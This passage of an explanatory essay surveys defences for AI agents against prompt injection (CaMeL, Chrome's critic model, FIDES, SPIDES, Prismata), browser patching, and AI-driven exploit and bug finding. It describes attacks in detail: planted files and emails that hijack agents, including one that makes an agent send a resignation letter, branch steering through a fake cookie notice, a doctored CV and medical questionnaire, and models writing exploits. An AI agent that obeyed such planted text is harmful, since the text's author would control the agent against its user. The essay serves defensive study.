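address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it:

1. It fetches the notes and labels them. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which develops CaMeL further, a label records where a value came from and who may read it.
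2. It gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns a name and an address. Both inherit the notes' label, since they come from the notes.
3. It fetches the document, which has a label of its own.
4. Before it sends anything, it runs a *policy*, a short function that examines the proposed action and the labels on its inputs, and either allows the action or denies it.

The policy for sending email might require an address that the user already trusts. Bob's address meets that requirement but the attacker's doesn't, so the interpreter stops and can ask the user. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, though they work more like the labels in Netscape's data tainting than like Hardy's unforgeable references.

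The division of labour can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the request but not the notes.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish two properties. *Control flow integrity* means that the plan alone fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Any dual-LLM design that writes its plan before reading untrusted text has this property. *Data flow security* means that untrusted text can't corrupt the values those actions use. CaMeL relies on its policies for this, so its data flow security is only as good as those policies.

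A plan can also undermine the first guarantee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes tests in which CaMeL ran with its policies off and the user asked it to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that took instructions from the file and carried them out with whichever tool fitted. The program ran exactly as written, which let whoever wrote the file control the agent. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in those tests.

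The design does not ensure that the quarantined model's answers are accurate. That model can return the wrong document name or a misleading summary, and the interpreter will pass either along if the policy permits.

Published results on the AgentDojo tasks agree that CaMeL protects well against injections but differ on how much it reduces usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections with comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. *The LLMbda Calculus*, which also presents a competing system, likewise found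 that CaMeL's usefulness collapsed once its policies were on.

Rivals have little reason to tune someone else's system, so 29 of 97 is probably too low. But the number of tasks CaMeL completes depends a lot on the policies and the model, so a single completion rate doesn't mean much.

Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed, a case CaMeL's designers don't claim to protect. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews to the user. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) explains an identical case with a different system. The user asked for hotel A and a planted review recommended hotel B. The agent booked hotel A but repeated the reviews, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because its scoring checks for hotel B's name.

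### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's agent, by contrast, lets its planning model read web pages, so hostile text can reach it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes before the browser carries it out. Parker credits the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered page text, and it checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it doesn't, the critic vetoes the action and gives the planner feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

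This handles the delivery address case, which comparing origins couldn't. The user asked the agent to put the address in the shop's order form, not in a public reply, and the critic can check each action against that request.

The critic's answer is still a model's judgement, and it gives no guarantee like CaMeL's. Parker writes that web content can't poison the critic *directly*, but an attacker may have some indirect influence, because a hijacked planner chooses the actions that the critic reviews. The critic also has less information than the planner. If a planted review leads the planner to buy a worse speaker, the purchase still looks like the task. Chrome also requires the user's confirmation before purchases, payments and messages. Parker doesn't give a success rate for the critic itself.

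In exchange, Chrome's planner can look at a page and decide what to do next, which CaMeL's can't.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, tried to keep both that flexibility and the guarantee. Their system, FIDES, chooses one action at a time instead of writing a complete plan in advance, and it keeps a label on the context itself. When a tool returns something that would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, while trusted material stays visible.

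FIDES also tracks who may read each item. Anything made from two items is open only to people who could read both:

readers(result) = readers(item 1) ∩ readers(item 2)

If Ann and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

A rule like this would stop the attacker from stealing the door code in the building manager's old email, a theft that a working sandbox allowed. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. The attacker was neither, so a policy that checks readers would block the reply. It would also block a reply to caterers who really needed the code, and the user would have to step in.

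Sometimes the planning model needs information from a hidden item before it can continue. Suppose the user wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model check for such a request and accept only yes or no as its output. The planning model receives that answer, while the details of the meeting stay in a variable. A yes or no carries one bit, which is far too little for an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the answer through.

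On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policies off and none with them on. The policies reduced the number of tasks completed, but the variables limited the loss. When Costa and colleagues applied the same policies to the ordinary agent, the share of tasks it completed in Slack, a workplace chat program, fell from 93% to 20%. FIDES completed 48% with the policies on.

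FIDES's guarantee covers direct flows of private data but not indirect ones. If the agent calls one tool when a medical test is positive and another when it is negative, someone who can see which tool it called learns the result. Netscape's remedy for the same problem was to label the whole script, but Costa and colleagues decided that an equivalent would forbid too much.

### SPIDES and Prismata

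FIDES and CaMeL rely on each tool doing one known thing, such as sending an email, and on data arriving with some indication of who wrote it. Neither holds in a browser, where a click can open a link or delete an account, and an online shop's page can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's card details, all from a single origin.

SPIDES, published in October 2026 by a team that includes several of FIDES's designers, relies on website owners to supply the missing labels. The user keeps a list of sites whose owners they trust. Those owners add attributes to their HTML that mark each part of a page as trusted or untrusted and specify which sites may receive it. On a labelled shop page, the agent might see "Latest review:" followed by the name of a variable instead of the review. If the agent needs the text, it can reveal the variable, but that makes its context untrusted.

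From then on, SPIDES asks the user before the agent clicks or submits anything on a trusted site, where the user may have an account. Sending private data elsewhere also needs approval, unless the site's owner has listed the destination.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that the attacker dictates whatever a model writes after reading hostile text, and SPIDES still blocked every attack with all five models they tried. SOPGuard, which asks for approval only when data crosses between origins, let through 53% to 73% of the attacks, including many that stayed on one site.

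SPIDES completed 86% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 91% for the unprotected agent. But with Claude Opus 5.5, it completed more than the unprotected agent, 67% compared with about 58%. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the model from handling files containing passwords or phishing messages, and hiding those files avoided some of the blocks.

The result of zero successful attacks depends partly on the researchers' assumption that users always refuse an approval request the attacker has influenced. SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task. It asks at the right moments, but real users who approve nearly everything, as Claude Code's did, would probably let some attacks through.

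*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, July 2026) uses language models instead of website owners to work out the labels, and restricts what each model can read. A page is a tree, in which a section contains a list, the list contains a review, and so on. To decide whether the agent may use a particular button, Prismata shows a model the user's task, the button and the elements that enclose it, and nothing else on the page. A hostile review doesn't enclose the "change password" button, so it can't influence the decision about that button.

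In another step, Prismata reads the tree from the top down. If a heading or a container's name shows that reviews come next, Prismata marks everything inside as untrusted before any model reads it. No element can be more trusted than the one that contains it. Ordinary software then removes the untrusted parts that the task doesn't need, or makes them read-only.

This leaves a gap when hostile text encloses a button and there is no warning above it. Villa and Tan looked for such cases on real websites. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 enclosed something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier warning. Most of the 94 were ordinary links.

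In tests with hostile pop-ups, Prismata cut the attackers' success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Attacks adapted to Prismata never worked, though the researchers tried them on only 20 tasks. Models supply the labels, so the protection isn't absolute. A human expert would have withheld between 1% and 7% of the elements that Prismata let the agent use.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it | Overhead |
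|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 and 0 | 70–99% and 41–59%, by type of task | Not optimised |
| SPIDES, five models | 57.5–95.7% and 0% | 58–91% and 67–86% | $0.37–1.42 per task, up from $0.17–0.66 |
| Prismata, GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% and 0.7% | 29.9% and 26.6% | $1.62 per 20 tasks, up from $1.11, and about 2.5 times the model time |

The systems can't be ranked by comparing rows, because the tasks, attacks and models all differ. Prismata's 26.6% is low mainly because it was built on a weak agent. The most useful comparison is within each row, where the newer systems seem to lose much less performance than FIDES did with GPT-4o. Better models explain part of this difference. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

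### When the next step depends on the page

The planner can't write a program in advance for a request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, because the steps depend on tasks it hasn't read. Costa and colleagues call such work *data-dependent*. By their count, it makes up only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

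Villa and Tan go further and argue that every web browsing task is data-dependent. A planner that can't see the page doesn't know where the buttons are or what they do, so they think CaMeL's method won't work on the web without changes.

Foerster and colleagues, who adapted CaMeL to operate a computer through its screen, disagree. They argue that screens are predictable enough for a planner to prepare for what might appear. For example, a plan can include a check for a cookie notice, with a step to close it if there is one and otherwise carry on. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which case applies. Plans for operating a computer averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about five tool calls for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in the computer-operating plans were fallbacks that never ran.

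The researchers report keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models, counting a task as a success if any of five attempts works. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently do unprotected, the protected version completed 28% with a single attempt. So the method can work on a live screen, but few people would choose to use it in this form. The researchers argue that the result depends mostly on how well the planner reasons, and should improve as models do. A fixed plan used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while a version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

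SPIDES instead lets the agent look at the page and then restricts what it does afterwards. It completed 92% to 99% of the data-dependent tasks in its benchmark. But the researchers used what they call the negative version of each task, apparently the one in which the condition isn't met and the agent has less to do. Tasks in which the agent makes a purchase or payment based on what it finds on the page would need more approvals.

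### Who writes the policies

CaMeL relies heavily on its policies to stop attacks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* tested it without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. Someone has to write the policies for each tool, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies on benchmarks draw on the full specification of the tools and their environment. A general assistant whose user connects a new service every week has no such specification.

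The CaMeL paper concedes that users would have to specify and maintain policies, and that frequent questions wear people out. Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence of its kind, but after two decades of struggling with security policies professionally, he was still "deeply nervous" about any system that requires ordinary users to think about them.

SPIDES moves the job of labelling pages to website owners. Zverev and colleagues argue that this is similar to adding descriptions for blind users' screen readers, which many sites already do. Content Security Policy is a less encouraging precedent, because too few site owners adopted it. An owner's labelling mistake can also leave private data unprotected, and a cross-site scripting attack could change the labels. Prismata is much easier to deploy because it needs no help from site owners, but its labels are guesses.

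Designers can also reduce how often security rules interrupt the agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes PRUDENTIA, an agent that, unlike earlier ones, knows the policies in advance and takes them into account when it plans. If it needs something untrusted, it can ask the user to vouch for that item once instead of approving each later action. This should mean fewer questions, but each answer matters more, because a user who vouches for a hostile document clears it for the rest of the task.

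### False values in an approved plan

An attacker who can't change the plan can still feed it false data. In the example with Bob, text planted in the notes could change the document's name, so that Bob receives the wrong file. No policy will block this if Bob is allowed to read that file.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a worse case, which they call *branch steering*. Their agent's plans routinely include looking for a cookie notice and clicking on it. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported its position, and the agent clicked on it and arrived at the attacker's website without departing from the plan. The researchers tried two extra checks, one that compared the screen with the page's code and one that asked a second model, but attacks got past both. CaMeL's policies wouldn't have helped much either, because a click at a point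 on the screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could be applied to.

They reply that the attacker is still confined to actions the plan already contains. One deception can steer a routine step such as closing a notice, but redirecting a bank transfer would take several that fit together, and the attacker would have to predict the plan.

Restricting the quarantined model to short answers can block planted instructions but still let false data through. Zverev and colleagues tested UCM, a system that hides untrusted text but lets numbers and choices from a list reach the main model without a label. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but when the attacker planted false data instead, between 43% and 63% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. A one-bit answer is too small to hold an instruction, but it can still be wrong about whether an invoice has been approved. SPIDES stopped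 the false-data attacks by keeping the label on the answer and asking the user before acting on it. Its labels name websites rather than people, so it can't always distinguish an authorised recipient from an unauthorised one on the same site.

If a shopper asks for the best-reviewed speaker, the agent has to base its choice on strangers' reviews. Labels can prevent a review from changing the delivery address or emptying the bank account, but a false review can still lead the agent to buy the wrong speaker. Villa and Tan leave that problem to the shop's moderators, who were already dealing with false reviews long before agents existed.

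## Finding and patching holes

All the boundaries described so far depend on software, which has bugs. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one that remained in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who had taken over a renderer could use it to make the browser process read files on the user's disk, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent. Browser makers therefore also have to find such holes and repair them on users' computers before attackers can do much with them. Faster repairs shorten the window of vulnerability, one of the three factors in Chrome's account of risk.

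### From report to restart

Google divides the life of a security bug into five steps. Someone finds the bug, and someone *triages* it, which means checking that it is real, rating its severity and assigning it to a developer. The developer fixes it and Google releases a new version, but the user remains exposed until the last step, which is restarting Chrome.

A person used to spend 5 to 30 minutes triaging each report, and sometimes longer. Software now does much of this work. It discards spam and duplicates, runs the reporter's demonstration on the affected versions, estimates the severity and finds the right developer. AI also helps with the repair. One agent writes several candidate fixes, another criticises them and others write tests. A human developer then reviews the result.

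In Chrome's early years, testing was often the bottleneck, because a fix for one feature can break another. By 2009 the developers were running more than 10,000 automatic tests after every change. They also used a farm of virtual machines to open a million websites in each test version and watched for crashes.

Chrome has installed its updates silently since 2008. In the original design, an updater checked for a new version every five hours. Google offered each version to a fraction of users first, in case it had faults. The updater installed the new version beside the old one, and Chrome switched to the new version the next time the user started the browser.

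Waiting for that restart can now be one of the longest delays. Google says triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days. That estimate is presumably for urgent bugs, since Google also says fixes typically take weeks to reach most users. But someone with dozens of tabs open may put off restarting for a long time. On Macs, Chrome 150 restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also researching *dynamic patching*, which would replace renderers and other background processes one at a time while the browser keeps running. This is possible only because Chrome's designers had already split the browser into separate processes for security.

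Browser makers also pay outsiders to report bugs. These *bug bounties* give people who find flaws an alternative to selling them to attackers. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that an anonymous researcher received $55,000 for a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. But AI has strained the system. By March 2026 Google had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and it changed its bounty programme to favour reports that add to what its own tools find.

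### Chrome's release cycle

A finished fix also has to wait for the next release. When Eric Lawrence wrote about XSS filters, a new version of Chrome took about six weeks to arrive. Chrome moved to a four-week cycle in 2021 and began weekly security updates in 2023, according to Mason and Ravichandran (2026) in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*. The two-week cycle began on 8 September 2026 with Chrome 153.

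| Period | New version of Chrome | Planned security updates |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | About every six weeks | Every two weeks, from Chrome 77 |
| 2021 to 2023 | Every four weeks | Every two weeks |
| 2023 to September 2026 | Every four weeks | Weekly |
| Since 8 September 2026 | Every two weeks | Weekly, with a pilot of two a week |

Google can also release an unscheduled update for a critical flaw, according to Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ*.

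The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming public and users' machines running it. Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) reports that the gap averaged 35 days before Chrome 77 and about 15 days once security updates came every two weeks. These figures count only the time until the update ships, not the wait for a restart. Google expected weekly updates to deliver fixes 3.5 days sooner on average.

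Simple arithmetic gives the same number. If updates come every *T* days and a fix is equally likely to be ready at any point between two of them, then:

average wait = *T* / 2

The average wait for the next update is 7 days with updates every two weeks and 3.5 days with weekly updates. Two updates a week would reduce it to 1.75 days. Each doubling of the pace saves half as much time as the one before, and doesn't shorten testing or restarting.

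Faster releases also give companies less time to check that an update won't break their own software. Google lets them stay on a version called Extended Stable, which changes every eight weeks. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) recommends the two-week version as the more secure choice for most employees, and argues that smaller releases make it easier to trace the cause of a problem.

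### The race after a fix

Chrome and Firefox are built from public code, so a fix is public before most users have it. Ressler (2023) warns Chrome's developers in *The Chromium Chronicle #32* that criminals and exploit brokers can see each fix as soon as it enters the code. A change that adds a length check, for instance, shows a reader where the version people are still running lacks one. Google may keep its discussion of a bug private until most users have updated, but it can't hide the change itself.

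An *N-day* attack exploits a flaw that already has a public fix. Working backwards from the fix to an exploit used to require scarce experts. In a 2020 analysis of 25 such flaws, the security firm Mandiant found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much faster language models can exploit flaws that have already been patched. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, took 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. They gave each model the changed lines of code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access, and the researchers withheld Mozilla's tests for the fixes, which would have made the job easier.

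A model first had to write a script that crashed the unpatched engine but not the patched one, to prove it had found the right bug. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, and for 13 of them within 40 minutes. The model then had to use the crash to read a secret file that scripts can't normally reach. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two. For these 18 bugs, the median time between the public fix and the Firefox release containing it was 19 days.

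The researchers tested the engine on its own. In the full browser, each exploit would have given the attacker control of only one sandboxed process, and the attacker would still have needed a way to escape the sandbox and reach victims. But the test shows that defenders can no longer rely much on exploits taking weeks of expert work.

Keeping source code secret wouldn't restore much of that time. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, so for 21 Windows fixes the models had to compare compiled files. Mythos Preview still turned eight of the fixes into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for an average of about $2,000 each.

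### How many holes attackers use first

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 across all kinds of products for Google's threat intelligence group. Operating systems accounted for 39 of them and browsers for less than 10% (at most eight), a historical low.

Techzine (2026) reports that Google fixed eight exploited zero-days in Chrome alone that year. That would leave none for Safari and Firefox, so the two counts probably classify some flaws differently. Both yearly counts are small, given that billions of devices open strangers' pages every day.

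Chrome's record for 2026 is about the same so far. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the year's eighth exploited zero-day on 10 November. At least two of the earlier flaws, patched in June and early September, were in V8 and let a page run code only inside the sandbox, so the attackers probably combined each with another flaw.

Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* covers the September flaw. Less than a week later, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (Markovic, 2026) reported another, which Google patched in a release with 230 security fixes.

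Google's patch times varied a lot. It learned of the November flaw on the 6th and had patched it by the 10th. In late April it learned of the V8 flaw that earned the $55,000 bounty, and it patched that one in June. SecurityWeek found no information about the attacks that used the V8 flaw, so it isn't clear whether they continued throughout those weeks.

Little is public about the victims, but more is known about the attackers. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. These vendors sell spyware and concentrate on phones and browsers. Charrier and colleagues write that the vendors' customers have used zero-days in attacks that erode civil liberties and human rights. An expensive exploit loses its value once someone notices it, so buyers have a reason to save it for selected people.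 Most users are probably not worth the cost, but those selected may have a great deal to lose.

The counts include only attacks that were detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues think the low number for browsers shows that hardening works, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Counting flaws also doesn't measure the number of victims, since an attack that uses three flaws adds three to the total, even though a single flaw used against thousands of people may add only one. The figures also exclude N-day attacks, so they leave out people who were attacked because they hadn't restarted their browser.

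### Firefox in 2026

Throughout 2025 Mozilla fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month. In April 2026 it fixed 423.

The increase began with a two-week project in which Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's code. After 20 minutes the model reported a *use-after-free* bug in the JavaScript engine. In this kind of bug, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and an attacker may have put something else there in the meantime. Three researchers confirmed the bug, and by the time they had reported it to Mozilla, the model had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. The project covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Mozilla classified 22 of the bugs as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity.

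Mozilla then built its own search system and tried it with several models, including an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs found with that model. Mozilla's public advisory has only 41 entries because three of them each group many bugs together, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a new system in which the model had to write and run a test case that triggered each suspected bug, which weeded out speculation. A few months earlier, most AI-written bug reports had been plausible but wrong, and developers had lost time disproving them. When the model looked for ways out of the sandbox, it could change the code of the sandboxed process, as an attacker in control of that process could, but no code outside it.

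Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as opening a page, can trigger the bug, even if nobody has built an exploit. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit the bug, because testing each bug would take time away from fixing them.

Some of the bugs that Mozilla has made public were very old. One had been in the code for 20 years. Another was in the code for tables, which stored a number in 16 bits:

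2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535

A page with enough table rows could get past a check and cause a numeric overflow. Another bug broke the principle behind Chrome's handling of site icons. A sandboxed process that an attacker had taken over could send a wallpaper image to Firefox's privileged process, which decoded the image itself. An attacker who also knew of a flaw in the image decoder could have used it to escape the sandbox.

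Some existing defences held. JavaScript objects inherit features from shared templates called prototypes, and researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes that privileged code relied on. Mozilla had responded by making these prototypes unchangeable by default, instead of fixing each case separately. Logs from the new search showed that the model tried to escape this way many times and failed. Opus 4.6 also turned its own findings into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and both exploits worked only because Anthropic had removed the sandbox and some other protections from the test.

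### Whether the bugs will run out

Google (2022) took the traditional view that some security bugs are inevitable, so a browser's architecture and the speed of repairs often matter more than any single bug. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the more ambitious claim that the number of defects is limited and that it is becoming possible for defenders to find them all.

Mozilla argues that attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one bug and can spend months looking for it, while defenders have to find them all. Automatic tools missed many bugs that a skilled person could find by reading the code, and there were never enough skilled people to read all of it. If a model can find everything that the best people can, defenders can search the whole browser cheaply. Mozilla had found no type of bug that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. The model also hadn't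 found any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla doesn't expect future models to uncover kinds of bugs that nobody can understand, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they could reason about.

Attackers can also use these models. When Anthropic repeated the exploit test in which Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that defenders could go first, but The Next Web reports that unauthorised users got access on the day of the announcement by guessing the model's web address. Every repair also starts a race of the kind that Xiao and colleagues measured. When Mozilla publishes 271 fixes, it protects everyone who updates, but each fix also gives attackers a clue about how to attack people who haven't updated.

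Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla, provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Browser makers are better placed to do this than almost anyone else. Makers of medical devices and industrial controls are much worse placed, since their products may go months between updates.

Even if a browser has a finite number of bugs, developers change its code every day and can introduce new ones. Google reports that its AI checks stopped more than 20 new vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs might then grow in complexity as fast as the tools for finding them. Google and Mozilla also try to prevent whole classes of bugs, for example by moving code to Rust.

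Chrome offers an early test of Mozilla's argument. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put the total for 2026 at over 1,800 by the end of July. If useful bugs were running low, attackers should have had fewer to exploit, but at least three of the year's eight known zero-days came after that. This shows that useful bugs haven't run out yet, but the numbers are too small to refute Mozilla's argument, and some of the attackers may have been using up exploits they already had.

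### Retraining as a patch

AI companies have begun to describe their work on prompt injection in similar terms. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, sets out what the company calls a rapid response loop for its agentic browser:

1. A language model acts as the attacker and proposes a planted instruction.
2. A simulator shows how the Atlas agent would react, including its private reasoning.
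3. The attacker revises the instruction and tries again, several times if necessary. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train it on its successes and failures.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent's model to ignore the attacks that worked, concentrating on those that the current version handles worst.
5. It sends the new version to all Atlas users.

In one example, the attacker wrote an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained and released a new version before it published the example. It also used what it learned to improve the monitoring and other software around the model.

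OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of attackers because it has more computing power than most of them and can read reasoning that outsiders can't see. The post gives no success rates from before or after the update. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Outside tests support that caution. About five weeks after the post, Atlas in Agent Mode still obeyed the simple instruction that Roesner and Kohlbrenner planted. The update may well have stopped the resignation email and similar attacks, but it evidently didn't stop this one. Later training against GPT-Red made OpenAI's models much more resistant, though not immune to attacks from outside.

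### How a code fix differs from retraining

A bug in code is in a specific place, so the developer who repairs the table bug can identify the 16-bit number and the check that failed to protect it. Nobody can identify the part of a model that obeyed the resignation email, because the behaviour comes from a huge number of parameters that also let the model follow the user's legitimate requests. Retraining adjusts many of these parameters at once.

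The location also determines how much a repair covers. Adding a missing length check to a parser stops every input that is too long, including ones nobody has thought of. When a developer trains a model to ignore one email, the model will probably ignore similar emails too, but nobody can say in advance how similar they have to be. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded largely by finding texts just outside what the defences covered.

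According to Anthropic's account of its Firefox work, a good patch must make the original bug impossible to trigger, and the program must still do everything it did before. Developers check the first requirement with the test case that revealed the bug, which they keep as a *regression test* and run after every later change in case the bug comes back. They check the second with the program's existing tests. Passing both checks is good evidence that the patch fixed this particular bug, but it doesn't prove that the patch covers every route to the bug or that the browser has no others.

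A developer can rerun the resignation email on a retrained model as well. If the model ignores it, the developer has learned that this wording failed this time. To learn more, they have to try many new attacks and estimate a rate. Suppose they try 1,000 and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no successes would be:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The test can't comfortably rule out a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, one email sent to a thousand inboxes would hijack three agents on average. Even this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A stronger attacker can succeed far more often, as Gray Swan's did against Claude Opus 5.

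Retraining can also change behaviour unrelated to the attack. A model retrained to resist malicious instructions in emails may also reject legitimate ones from the user's manager. Developers can test for this, but they have no complete list of what the model should do, and its tasks are far more varied than a parser's.

These differences make Mozilla's optimism hard to transfer to language models. That optimism depends on the fact that people designed Firefox in parts they can understand, so its defects are limited in number and recognisable. No one designed a language model's parameters that way, and a planted instruction can be worded in practically endless ways. Testing with an automated attacker can make successful attacks rarer and harder to find, but there is no finite list of defects to finish fixing.

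Developers can patch the software around a model in the way browser makers patch browsers. Anthropic could repair the leak in Claude Cowork because the flaw was in the proxy's rule about keys, and a developer can test the new rule. The more an agent's safety depends on such rules, the more of its flaws developers can fix this way.

### Hosted models and released weights

Fixes are easier to deliver for models than for browsers, as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once the developer replaces the model, users get the new version with their next request, without restarting anything. Attackers also have less opportunity to exploit a hole by studying its fix, because a hosted model's parameters are secret and the old and new versions can't be compared directly. They can still try their old attacks on the new model and rewrite the ones that fail.

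The advantage disappears when a developer releases a model's *weights*, the file of parameters that lets anyone run it. The developer can publish a better version later but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Firefox comes with an updater that replaces old copies, but a file of weights doesn't. Each company that built an agent on the old model has to notice the new one, test it and switch. Attackers can download the same weights, use the model's internals to develop an attack in private, and launch it against every company that hasn't switched.

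At least those companies have a reason to update, because prompt injection harms them and their customers. With jailbreaks, the person running the model is the attacker. If an old version will help with something the new one refuses, that person will keep the old version.

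## Harms that containment does not stop

Someone who keeps an old model because it will answer a dangerous question doesn't have to get past any boundary. The model writes the answer, the software displays it, and the harm comes from what the person does next. Several other harms pass through channels such as forms, payments and replies, which a browser or an agent must leave open to be useful.

### Phishing and deception

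A fake bank page displays text and pictures and sends whatever the visitor types to its own server. Any legitimate page with a form does the same, so a sandbox has nothing to block. Barth and colleagues therefore listed phishing among the attacks that Chromium's architecture gave no additional protection against. They noted that an attacker who has taken over a renderer could make phishing more convincing by altering a window that is showing the real bank's site.

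Chrome handled phishing with separate features. It highlighted the domain name in the address bar, put a mark beside sites that had passed a stricter identity check, and covered known phishing sites with a full-page warning. The marks probably did little. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews an eye-tracking study in which none of 16 people looked at the lock icon while browsing normally. In another study, the identity mark did not help 27 people tell phishing sites from real ones.

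An attacker can deceive an agent's user indirectly, by corrupting work that the user then relies on. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with deliberately compromised agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. When the only protection was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and to 25% with a pop-up that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the gap between the last two figures is weak evidence that the pop-up worked better. Technical experts did slightly worse than everyone else in all three groups.

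These figures describe what happens after an attack on the agent has succeeded. The attacks worked nearly every time on GPT-4o, which is much easier to hijack than current models. But better models don't make users more observant, and users who rarely see a corrupted result may check even less often.

### Answers that do harm when someone reads them

In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, someone had tampered with a medical questionnaire, and the agent used it to write a report with a skewed diagnosis. Participants rated this the most serious of the nine attacks, yet only 7.3% noticed it. No rule about files or network connections would have stopped the attack, because the agent read a file the user wanted it to read and wrote the report the user had requested.

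Browsers have always displayed false medical advice, and nobody calls that a security flaw. This precedent applies only partly to models. Many people see the same web page, so one of them may recognise the error and complain, but a model writes its answer for one person, who has often asked because they can't judge the matter themselves.

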